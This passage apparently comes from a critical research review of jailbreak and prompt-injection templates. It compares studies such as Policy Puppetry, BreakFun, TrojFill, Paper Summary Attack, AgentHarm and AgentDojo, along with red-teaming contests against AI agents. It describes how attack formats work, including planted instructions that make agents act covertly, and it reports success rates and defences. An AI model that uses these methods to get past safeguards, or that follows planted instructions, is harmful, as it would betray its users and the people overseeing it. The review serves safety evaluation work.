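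The closest they came to testing the format alone was a demonstration on a healthcare chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to answer any request for medical advice with a fixed apology, then got past the instruction with a policy-style prompt. This single example is consistent with the idea that models give weight to text that looks like configuration. But they wrote the prompt for that particular chatbot, and it overrode a rule in a system prompt rather than a refusal the model had learned in training.

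Press coverage added little. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, repeats HiddenLayer's claims without a new test or a comment from any developer. It and TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) call the technique prompt injection, a term that fits better when the instructions are hidden in a file that an agent reads. The prompt is a jailbreak in HiddenLayer's main tests because the user types it.

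No developer seems to have responded publicly, and nobody seems to have retested the prompt independently. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the result, since its post concludes that models can't monitor themselves and recommends the company's own product. The screenshots make it believable that some version of the prompt worked on several leading models in April 2025, but how often it worked is unknown.

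### Fixed and embedded templates

Policy Puppetry, like DAN and AIM, has a slot for the payload. Kim, Na and Choi (2025) argue in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* that single-slot templates are too uniform to represent real attacks, because almost all of the text is the same every time. In November 2025 they proposed the embedded template, which spreads the payload through the document.

To show the difference, here is an invented kitchen notice in both forms, with the harmless payload "How long should I boil an egg?"

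| Part of the notice | Fixed template | Embedded template |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Notice for kitchen staff | Notice for kitchen staff: boiling eggs |
| Body | Answer this question: How long should I boil an egg? | Explain how many minutes an egg needs in boiling water. |
| Footer | Keep the notice under fifty words. | Keep the egg timings under fifty words. |

If the payload changes to "How do I prune a rose?", only the question changes in the fixed version, while all three parts change in the embedded one. A fixed template is a + x + b. An embedded template needs a rewriter R, usually another language model, which takes the original text t and the payload and writes a new prompt:

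T(x) = R(t, x)

This makes success harder to interpret. If R works badly, the prompt may no longer contain x, and an answer to a milder question could count as a success. Kim and colleagues therefore checked whether the prompts still contained the original requests. They took 20 templates and 22 harmful requests, two from each of eleven categories, and had GPT-4o write a prompt for each of the 440 combinations. (It refused 119 of them at first, and none after the researchers revised their instructions.) They then showed GPT-4o each prompt with the list of 22 requests and asked which one it contained. It chose correctly for 381 of the 440 prompts (86.59%), compared with about 4.5% expected from guessing.

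So the prompts usually keep the topic of the request. The test shows less about whether they keep the details, because the 22 requests cover very different subjects. A prompt that changed boiling eggs to poaching them would still be closer to the egg question than to the one about roses. GPT-4o was also checking its own writing. A fixed template would presumably score close to 100%, since it contains the request word for word.

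Kim and colleagues measured how much the prompts from one template vary as the request changes, for both fixed and embedded templates. They converted each prompt into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content, then measured how far the prompts spread out. The spread was five to six times as large for embedded templates on two of the four measures, and larger on the other two. This is true almost by definition, since more of the text changes in an embedded template. The paper does not compare how often the two kinds succeed, so it provides no evidence that embedding a payload makes a template stronger.

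Its test of harmfulness compares embedded templates with prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset in which language models wrote the whole prompt. GPT-4o answered both sets and graded the answers from 1 for a full refusal to 4 for full compliance. Embedded templates averaged 2.40 and the WildJailbreak prompts 2.29, both near the middle of the scale. Kim and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are mean scores.

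The difference of 0.11 is probably not meaningful. Kim and colleagues report significance tests for their measures of variety but none for this comparison. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is plausible on a four-point scale, the difference between 440 prompts and 1,500 would be about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. This calculation overstates the significance because it treats the 440 prompts as independent, although they come from only 20 templates.

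A more serious problem is that the WildJailbreak prompts received a larger share of 4s, so a judge that counted only full compliance would have reversed the ranking of the two sets. Kim and colleagues reply that those prompts are often vague and so get compliant answers that contain little harm. This may be right, but it is also a reason to doubt the comparison. The two sets contain different requests, with few about adult content or child exploitation in WildJailbreak, so their scores reflect the requests as well as the templates.

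### Three studies with success rates

Three other studies measured attack success rates for document formats.

- Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, ask the model to predict the output of a short program that defines a structured record. The model has to invent the contents of the record, and that is where the harmful text appears.
- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, use a form with blanks to fill in. The form's stated purpose is a safety critique, and the sensitive words of the payload are disguised. They call the method TrojFill.
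- Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Paper Summary Attack*, put the payload into one section of a summarised research paper, usually a paper about the safety of language models.

Their headline rates look similar, but the tests behind them differ:

| | BreakFun | TrojFill | Paper Summary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Requests | JailbreakBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 100 from JailbreakBench and AdvBench |
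| Judge | A language model, plus three people on every reply | A language model, with people checking top scores and conflicts | GPT-4o alone, counting only its top score |
| Tries per request | One | Up to ten, with a rewritten payload after each failure | Six, each with a different paper |
| Rival methods | One, rerun under the same conditions | Seven, with varying numbers of tries | Five, with between 5 and 100 tries |

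BreakFun has the strongest judging. Three experts classified every reply, and a reply counted as a success only if it had specific, usable details. The experts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.96), and their classifications matched the language model's on 97.5% of replies.

Keyword matching inflated some scores in the TrojFill study. On GPT-4o, it gave a rival method that rewrites requests in the past tense a score of 77%, but the human-checked judge gave it 12%, because most of the replies were harmless history. The human check lowered the language model judge's success rates for several rivals by two or three points, but didn't change its rate for TrojFill on any of the seven models tested. TrojFill's successes may have been clearer, but the paper doesn't mention whether the reviewers knew which method they were checking.

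The Paper Summary Attack counts a success if any of six papers works, so its rate is the combined success rate of six templates. On GPT-4o, that rate was 92% for one group of papers. If the six papers succeeded independently, each would need to work only about 34% of the time to reach 92%. The true rate for a single paper is probably higher, since successes tend to overlap, but it could be far below 92%. Extra tries matter less for TrojFill, which succeeded on the first attempt for over 70% of requests on most models and about 92% on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

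An overlap between the studies shows how much test conditions can affect a result. Lin and colleagues and Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas both tested what appears to be the same competing attack, CodeAttack, which hides requests in unfinished computer code, on the 8B version of Llama 3.1. Lin and colleagues allowed seven tries and reported a success rate of 88%, while Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas reported between 12% and 34%, depending on the variant. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in either paper, so the headline rates are not a sound basis for ranking the three attacks. None of the three studies compares its main results with the success rate of the same requests sent without an attack.

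With those cautions, all three attacks appear to be effective on the models tested. BreakFun averaged 89% overall, with about 98% on the seven models that Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas ran themselves and 78% on the six they reached through commercial services. They call this gap a "Guardrail Divide", but much of it comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a rate of 25%. Without that model, the commercial average would be 89%. In the direct comparison, on the twelve models where both attacks could run, BreakFun averaged 94% and the best CodeAttack variant averaged 56%.

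BreakFun adapted its record to each of the ten harm categories, so it is not quite one template. A generic version used for every category averaged 74% on three open models, against 94% for the adapted versions. The 74% is the better guide to payload transfer because it comes from one unchanged template.

TrojFill's success rates ranged from 77% on Llama 3 8B to 100% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-3.1, with 97% on GPT-4o. The finished prompts also transferred between large models. Those tuned on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 91% of requests to GPT-4o and 87% of requests to DeepSeek-3.1. Prompts tuned on GPT-4o succeeded only 17% of the time on Llama 3 8B, which tended to attempt the task but fail to decode the disguised words. Prompts tuned on Llama 3 8B used simpler disguises and succeeded on 93% of requests to Gemini-2.5-Flash.

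All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report by the networking and security company Cisco, single prompts succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4. Those tests used other attacks, so BreakFun or TrojFill might still work on the same models.

### Evidence for the formatting task

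Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas believe that structure draws the model into a technical task, and they tested this by removing one part of the attack prompt at a time. On three open models, the full prompt succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 35% without the structured record. Separately removing the other two parts lowered the success rate by only 22 and 8 points.

The record, however, gives the model both a structure to fill and field names that suggest what to put there. When the researchers replaced only the field names with neutral labels, the rate was 66%. In the additional failures, the model often completed the task but filled the record with harmless content. So completing the formatting task doesn't by itself produce a harmful answer, and roughly half of the record's effect comes from its field names.

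The researchers then tested whether the structure also makes harm harder to recognise. They asked three small models to classify BreakFun prompts as harmful or benign, and the models flagged 50% to 70% as harmful. When told to first copy out all the readable text as a plain list and judge each item, the models flagged 87% to 100%. Asking for careful reasoning without the copying raised detection by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The models could evidently recognise the harm in the request, which BreakFun leaves in plain words, but they often missed it inside the code.

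These are good experiments, and they establish that the structure matters, but not why. Deleting the record or copying the text into a list removes both a demanding task and a format that safety training may have missed. Separating these explanations would require comparing a demanding task with a trivial one in the same format. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that they did not examine the models' internal states.

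The differences between topics slightly favour the formatting task as the explanation. BreakFun worked on almost every model for malware, economic harm and disinformation, and least well for physical harm and sexual content. As with role-play, success should vary by topic if the cause is a conflict between objectives, but not if it is a complete gap in safety training. However, nearly all the resistance came from the commercial models, whose providers may run separate filters for physical harm and sexual content.

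The result also can't be applied to Policy Puppetry. BreakFun depends on a program that a computer could run, so it excludes formats such as JSON and XML, which don't execute. Policy Puppetry uses a policy file, which a model can read without simulating anything.

### Evidence for unfamiliar formats

Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of TrojFill's success to gaps in safety training, but they assert this and don't test it. Their ablation does bear on a simple version of the idea, in which any unusual-looking input will do. It separates the disguise on the payload from the form around it:

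| Model | Disguised payload, no form | Form, payload in plain words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 5% | 77% |

On the two larger models, disguising the words had almost no effect, while the form worked fairly well even with the payload in plain view. An odd appearance is therefore not enough to get a request through. This is still consistent with the explanation, which depends on whether the format was rare in the target model's safety training. Researchers had published jailbreaks based on Base64 and similar encodings by 2023, and OpenAI and Google have had time to train against them. A form that asks for a safety critique was presumably less familiar. Llama 3 8B shows the opposite pattern, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it reacts more to dangerous words than to the purpose of the whole prompt.

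Removing the critique, the part of the form that asks for an analysis of why the example is dangerous, lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 97% to 68%. The critique may help because it makes the task longer, or because it makes the request look as if it serves safety.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in one document format and then try a second format. If the refusals carried over, rarity would be a poor explanation.

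### Evidence for trusted text

Lin and colleagues started from earlier work suggesting that language models, like people, give extra weight to authoritative sources. They first tested ten papers from each of six fields, always putting the payload in the same kind of section. The results varied widely by field, so the layout of an academic paper can't explain them alone. GPT-4o produced harmful answers 45.6% of the time when the payload was in a physics paper and 4.8% when it was in a geography paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced none in five of the fields, but did so 25.8% of the time with papers on language-model safety.

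These results suggest that neither layout nor authority fully explains the effect, since a geography paper is as academic as a physics paper, though ten papers per field is a small sample. A simpler possibility is that a harmful example looks more natural in a paper about harmful prompts.

The main experiment compared safety papers that describe attacks with safety papers that describe defences:

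| Model | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% |
| Average | 64% | 83% |

A model's resistance to one document format does not reliably predict its resistance to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted BreakFun three times in four and every attack paper, but it answered 97% of the same requests when they were placed inside defence papers.

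Lin and colleagues then told the models that the attack papers were defence papers, and the reverse. On Llama 3.1, the false labels substantially raised success with attack papers and substantially lowered it with defence papers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also sensitive to the labels. Because the format and nearly all of the text stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that how a document is labelled affects whether the model refuses. The researchers also examined a model's middle layers as it processed the prompts. Harmful requests normally produce internal states associated with words like "Sorry", but these prompts produced states like those for harmless requests. That result would be expected under any of the three explanations.

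The relabelling result still doesn't show that the models trust authority, because both labels describe research papers, and the attack papers worked better on GPT-4o and Llama 2. The label may instead change the apparent purpose of the request from causing harm to preventing it. Or each developer may have trained its model on different examples. Claude would behave as it did here if Anthropic had taught it to refuse requests surrounded by descriptions of attacks, but had included few surrounded by descriptions of defences.

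## Templates carried over to agents that use tools

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to search the web, send an email or change a file. A program runs each call and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next. The user can type a template to the agent, as in all the cases so far, including the document formats. A third party can also plant one in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else.

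When a user types a jailbreak template, it has to overcome the model's training to refuse the request. A third party may instead want something ordinary, such as a new calendar entry, which the agent would add if its user asked. The agent's mistake is then to follow an instruction from the wrong person, and refusal training may not address that.

### When the user supplies the template

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, in 11 categories that include fraud, harassment and disinformation. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, for a total of 440. An agent needs two to eight different tools to finish a task. The tools are imitations, so no real email goes out. Every task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, such as finding an educational video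 about horses, downloading it and uploading it to two websites.

Refusal and completion get separate scores. For refusal, a language model reads everything the agent wrote, because some agents refuse only after several tool calls. For completion, each task has its own checklist, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. Most checks are fixed rules, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent that passes some checks gets partial credit, and the harm score is the average over all tasks. If the horse-video task had four equally weighted checks, an agent that found and downloaded the video but uploaded it to only one site would score 0.75.

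The template came from earlier work on chat models. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted it slightly, for example by mentioning the format for tool calls where the original mentioned the format of an answer. They tuned it mainly on a single task outside the test set, then gave the same text to 15 models, with one attempt per task. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Harm score, no template | Harm score, template | Refusals, no template | Refusals, template |
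|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 27.5% | 93.9% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

The template raised the harm score by more than five points on nine of the 15 models. Of the other six, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models rarely refused even without the template, so it had little effect. Claude 3 Haiku and the two larger Llama 3.1 models still refused most tasks. This is good evidence of payload transfer, since a template tuned mainly on one task worked on a large test set, but the evidence of model transfer is more mixed.

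A model that resists a template can still be easier to jailbreak another way. The template lowered Claude 3 Haiku's harm score from 11.1% to 6.6%, but requiring the model to call a tool, a setting some providers offer developers, raised the score to 33.9% without the template.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the template with a short instruction to refuse malicious requests added to the system prompt. The instruction cut the harm score from 72.7% to 9.5% on GPT-4o and from 68.7% to 29.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 80.5% to 79.5% on Mistral Large 2. They had tuned the template without this instruction and did not retune it, so an attacker who knew about the instruction might do better.

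### Whether a jailbroken agent stays competent

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make a chat model's answers worse. If the same were true of agents, a template might stop an agent from refusing but leave it unable to complete its task.

Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this by comparing an agent's scores on the harmful tasks it did not refuse with its scores on the harmless counterparts. With the template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82.0% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. Across all 15 models, scores on the harmful tasks averaged less than two points lower.

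The comparison is rough because the tasks a model doesn't refuse may be easier or harder than the full set. GPT-4o mini scored ten points lower on the harmful tasks, while Claude 3 Opus scored ten points higher, and a jailbreak is unlikely to have made Opus more competent. But a severe loss of competence on most models would still have shown up in the scores.

This template did little damage to the agent's performance partly because it leaves the request in plain words. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, which makes it harder to follow. The tasks are also easy by design, so any loss of ability is less likely to show. An agent that can still send three emails in the right order after a jailbreak might do worse on a job that takes hours.

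### Later models

The models in AgentHarm date from 2023 and 2024. Later figures for prompts that users type come from a public competition in March and April 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as that of a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded.

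*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, reports that direct attacks, in which the participant talks to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, in which the participant plants text in something the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1%. A session can contain several messages. These rates aren't comparable with AgentHarm's harm scores, because those come from one fixed prompt per task, while participants in the competition could experiment freely and many of their ideas failed.

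Planted text appears to have been the more effective route, with a success rate of 27.1% compared with 5.7% for the other route. The difference was larger for prohibited actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. Participants wrote different prompts for the two routes, so these results don't establish that the same words work better when planted.

One of the attacks submitted by competition participants is a true slot template, in which only the harmful task changes. In a single message, it succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper uses these figures to illustrate how widely an attack can apply, so they are probably among its better results.

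### When a third party plants the template

The second case is prompt injection. It is possible because a model receives its user's instruction and the contents of a file as one run of text, with no reliable way to mark which words are orders and which are only data. Call the user's instruction u. If the file has a slot between two passages d₁ and d₂, the model reads

u + d₁ + T(x) + d₂

where x is now the task that the attacker wants done, and T(x) is the template with that task in its slot. The attacker usually doesn't know u and can't change it.

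Here is a harmless example. A user asks an agent to summarise a file of meeting notes. The file begins "The printer is moving to the second floor" and ends "Next meeting on Thursday." Between these lines, a colleague has written "Add 'Water the plants' to the calendar for Friday." There is no persuasive text, so T(x) is just x. The user asked only for a summary, so the agent should report that line as part of the notes, or leave it out, but not act on it. (If the user had asked the agent to deal with whatever the notes required, adding the entry would be correct.)

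A judge that reads only the agent's reply can reach the wrong verdict here:

| What the agent does | Judge that reads the reply | Check of the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the notes and adds nothing | Failure | Failure |
| Writes that it has added the entry, but never calls the calendar tool | Success | Failure |
| Adds the entry on Friday and mentions it | Success | Success |
| Adds the entry on Friday without mentioning it | Failure | Success |

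The last row is the most worrying for the user, who sees a normal summary and has no reason to check the calendar. Tests therefore need to inspect what the agent changed, and should also record whether the user would have noticed.

### How much the template adds

*PIArena* (2026), a paper mainly about evaluating defences against prompt injection, separates benchmarks that use general text tasks from those that put a model in an agent's position. An early benchmark of the first type shows that an injected task may need little persuasion.

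In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) used seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarising. Each could be the target task, which the user wants done, or the injected task, which the attacker inserts into the text, giving 49 combinations. In one, an application prompts a model to summarise a passage that contains an instruction to correct the grammar of a sentence instead.

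The success score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the model did the injected task. On GPT-4, adding the injected task to the text without any wrapping scored 0.62 on average. Three techniques for wrapping it scored 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, and combining them scored higher than any one alone. Most of the success therefore came from the bare instruction, unlike with jailbreaks, where the bare request usually fails and the template accounts for most of the success.

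The difference makes sense, because developers don't train models to refuse grammar correction. Papers should therefore report an injection score alongside the score for the bare instruction, just as they should report an ASR alongside the rate for bare requests.

The composite scored 0.62 across ten models. This understates how often the models followed the injected instruction, since a model that is poor at grammar correction, for example, scores badly on that task even when it complies. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore also compared each reply with what the same model writes when asked to do the injected task directly, and that measure averaged 0.78. Larger models were generally easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success, though ten models is a small sample.

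Everything so far involves only text input and text output. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same crossed design to agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The emails, files and web pages in these settings contain marked places for injected text. In this framework, an attack is a template that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for each marked place.

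They paired every user task in a setting with every injected task for that setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Injected tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The ASR is the share of these pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Fixed code checks for this in the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

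Wording mattered more here than in the text benchmark. The paper's own template, which presents the injected task as something the agent must do first, clearly beat three earlier ones on GPT-4o. It succeeded on 45.8% of pairs when it addressed "the model" and "the user" in general terms. Using the correct names of both raised this only to 47.7%, but a wrong user name cut it to 23.2% and a wrong model name to 23.7%. A template that names its target may therefore transfer badly just because the name is wrong, which an attacker can fix by deleting it.

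### Attacks on tasks their designers had not seen

Fixed templates can make a newer model look safer than it is. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the best at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo.

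Staff from the institute and its UK counterpart developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the Workspace setting, then tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also succeeded in the Slack, travel and banking settings, which the team had not used during development.

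This is a better test of transfer than most in this field, because an attack that depended on details of the development tasks would have failed on the held-out ones. But the held-out tasks were *user* tasks, so the result shows that the attacks worked whatever the agent was doing for its user. It is weaker evidence that they would work for a new kind of malicious goal. The team also designed the attacks for the one model tested, so the result provides no evidence of transfer to other models.

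Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. The average success rate was 57% across five injected tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked more often than getting it to send out large amounts of the user's data. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single task, and it weights all five equally even though some are much more harmful than others.

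The institute then tried each of these attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each try, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had very little chance of working on any try.

AgentDojo remains a standard test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. The jump from 11% to 81% is a reason to check whether any new AgentDojo score comes from attacks written for the model being tested or from old ones reused.

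### Attacks that work across scenarios and models

Competitions are one source of new attacks. After the 2025 contest, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute selected 4,700 successful attacks, roughly 107 for each of the 44 scenarios, and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models did so in close to 100%. The second figure counts a scenario if any of the ten attacks worked, so it describes an attacker with a collection of attacks rather than one good template.

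*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks found on models that were harder to break usually also worked on easier ones, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that dealt only with planted instructions. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Across 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario had one marked slot in an email, web page, file or similar source. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply, as in the last row of the calendar table.

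Success rates ran from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including every failed experiment, so they can't be set beside AgentDojo's percentages. The share of scenarios that participants broke at least once tells a different story. It was 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The researchers left the four scenarios from a trial round out of these results.)

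To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry, but this isn't independent confirmation, since CAISI contributed to the analysis.

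Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions. The data fit this explanation, but selection could produce much of the same pattern. Only the strongest attacks succeed against a robust model, and these tend to work on weaker models too, whatever their mechanism. Participants could also try attacks on Claude that had already worked on several other models, which would make the 44 attacks look more transferable than attacks written for Claude alone. The researchers acknowledge that copying between models may have inflated transfer.

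They also looked for groups of near-identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group contains 63 successful attacks that present the whole interaction as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

The researchers call these attacks universal, but the 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. The count leaves out failures, so it doesn't give a success rate for the template. A single participant wrote all 63, which shows that one person's text, with small changes, can work in very different jobs. To estimate the success rate properly, someone would need to keep the template fixed, insert each scenario's goal and run the result on every model.

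The general techniques behind the attacks seem to transfer less well across types of agent. When Dziemian and colleagues ranked 27 techniques separately for tool use, coding and computer use, only one technique made the top three in all three lists. Participants chose what to try, so the rankings partly reflect their habits. But a template that works well on an email assistant may still work poorly on a coding agent.

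In the reruns, the collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro during the contest but not Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the improvement may be because nobody had yet written attacks for the newer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11% looked reassuringly low for the same reason.

In 2023 and 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues, like Liu, Jia and colleagues, found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In the later contest, the correlation between capability and vulnerability was slightly negative (−0.31) and not statistically significant. A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability, possibly because some companies have done more than others to train their models against injection.

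Two features of the contest limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning on most models. This may matter a little, since in one comparison the attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. The models are also no longer the newest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in 2026, the latest in August.

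### From text answers to tasks with several steps

A template's ASR on a chat model can be a poor guide to how well it works on an agent, where it may do better or worse.

It can be too high because an agent has to do more than agree. Roughly,

P(task done) = P(agent complies) × P(agent finishes, given that it complies)

A test on text mostly measures whether the model refuses. In AgentHarm, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only 3.5% of tasks with the template, so counting only refusals would give a success rate of about 96%, but the model's harm score was 56.1%. Llama 3.1 8B refused a third of the tasks but scored only 27.5%, partly because it often failed to write tool calls in the right format. Even on the harmless tasks, it scored 42.7%.

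The second factor tends to shrink as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a five-step task 59% of the time and a ten-step task 35% of the time. Real agents notice some mistakes and try again, so the decline is usually less steep. One of AgentDojo's injected tasks required GPT-4o to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both. In the Slack setting, where the attacker's goals included getting the agent to send a colleague a link, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. Attackers in that setting also controlled much more of the text that the agent read, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

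Agents also get more chances to refuse. A chat model that stops partway through a harmful answer may already have given the information away, whereas an agent that stops after the second of four tool calls has not completed the task. Some agents resist without refusing, which is harder to spot. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o start a task that called for a tweet encouraging self-harm, then write one discouraging it.

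Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools for a user's task before it read any outside text, and work without the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails would then have no way to send one. With the same template and model, this defence lowered the attack's success rate to 7.5%. It works only when the agent can plan which tools it will need. Also, in 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the task were enough for the attack too.

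The success rate falls further if success also requires hiding what happened. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. About 53% of those also passed the check on its final reply, for an overall success rate of 8.5%.

In the other direction, a chat test can make a template look weaker than it would be on an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks as requests that a model could answer in text, and compared refusal rates:

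| Model | Agent task, no template | Chat request, no template | Agent task, template | Chat request, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

Without a template, all four models refused the agent tasks less often than the chat requests. The researchers suggest that refusal training had focused on chat and did not fully carry over to agents, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. With the template, the gap was wider on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and unchanged on GPT-4o, while Claude 3 Haiku refused agent tasks more often than chat requests. The template may account for part of these differences, because the researchers had adapted it for agents. The test is also small. The percentages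 all fit a set of 44 requests, fewer than the 76 that the paper mentions, so a single request changes a result by more than two percentage points. The models are also old, and developers may since have trained newer ones to refuse harmful agent tasks more consistently.

Testers can distinguish an agent that resists an attack from one that can't do the injected task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo also runs each injected task by itself, as if the user had asked for it. If an agent can't book a hotel even then, its failure to book one under attack isn't evidence that it is secure, and a more capable model with the same weakness might carry out the attacker's task.

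## One unpublished template tested on 23 models

In August 2025, a researcher at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, was building monitors to catch agents that misbehave covertly. The researcher wrote a prompt that made a language model generate realistic examples for training the monitors. On 9 September, the researcher tried the prompt in an ordinary chat window and found that, with minor changes, it worked as a jailbreak template with a slot for any request, and the model answered in harmful detail.

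The researcher took two or three hours to get the template working reliably on one model. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without changes for individual models. The researcher posted the results of a larger test, using a refined version, on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, but did not publish the template.

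The template combines techniques that others had already published, as Policy Puppetry does. Its author measured success rates and also sent every request without the template, neither of which HiddenLayer did.

### The requests and the scoring

The 179 requests came from ClearHarm, a set made at the nonprofit FAR.AI. They concern biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code. In *ClearHarm* (2025), Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues say they wanted requests that no developer would want a model to answer. Older sets include requests for medical advice and extreme political opinions, which some developers allow.

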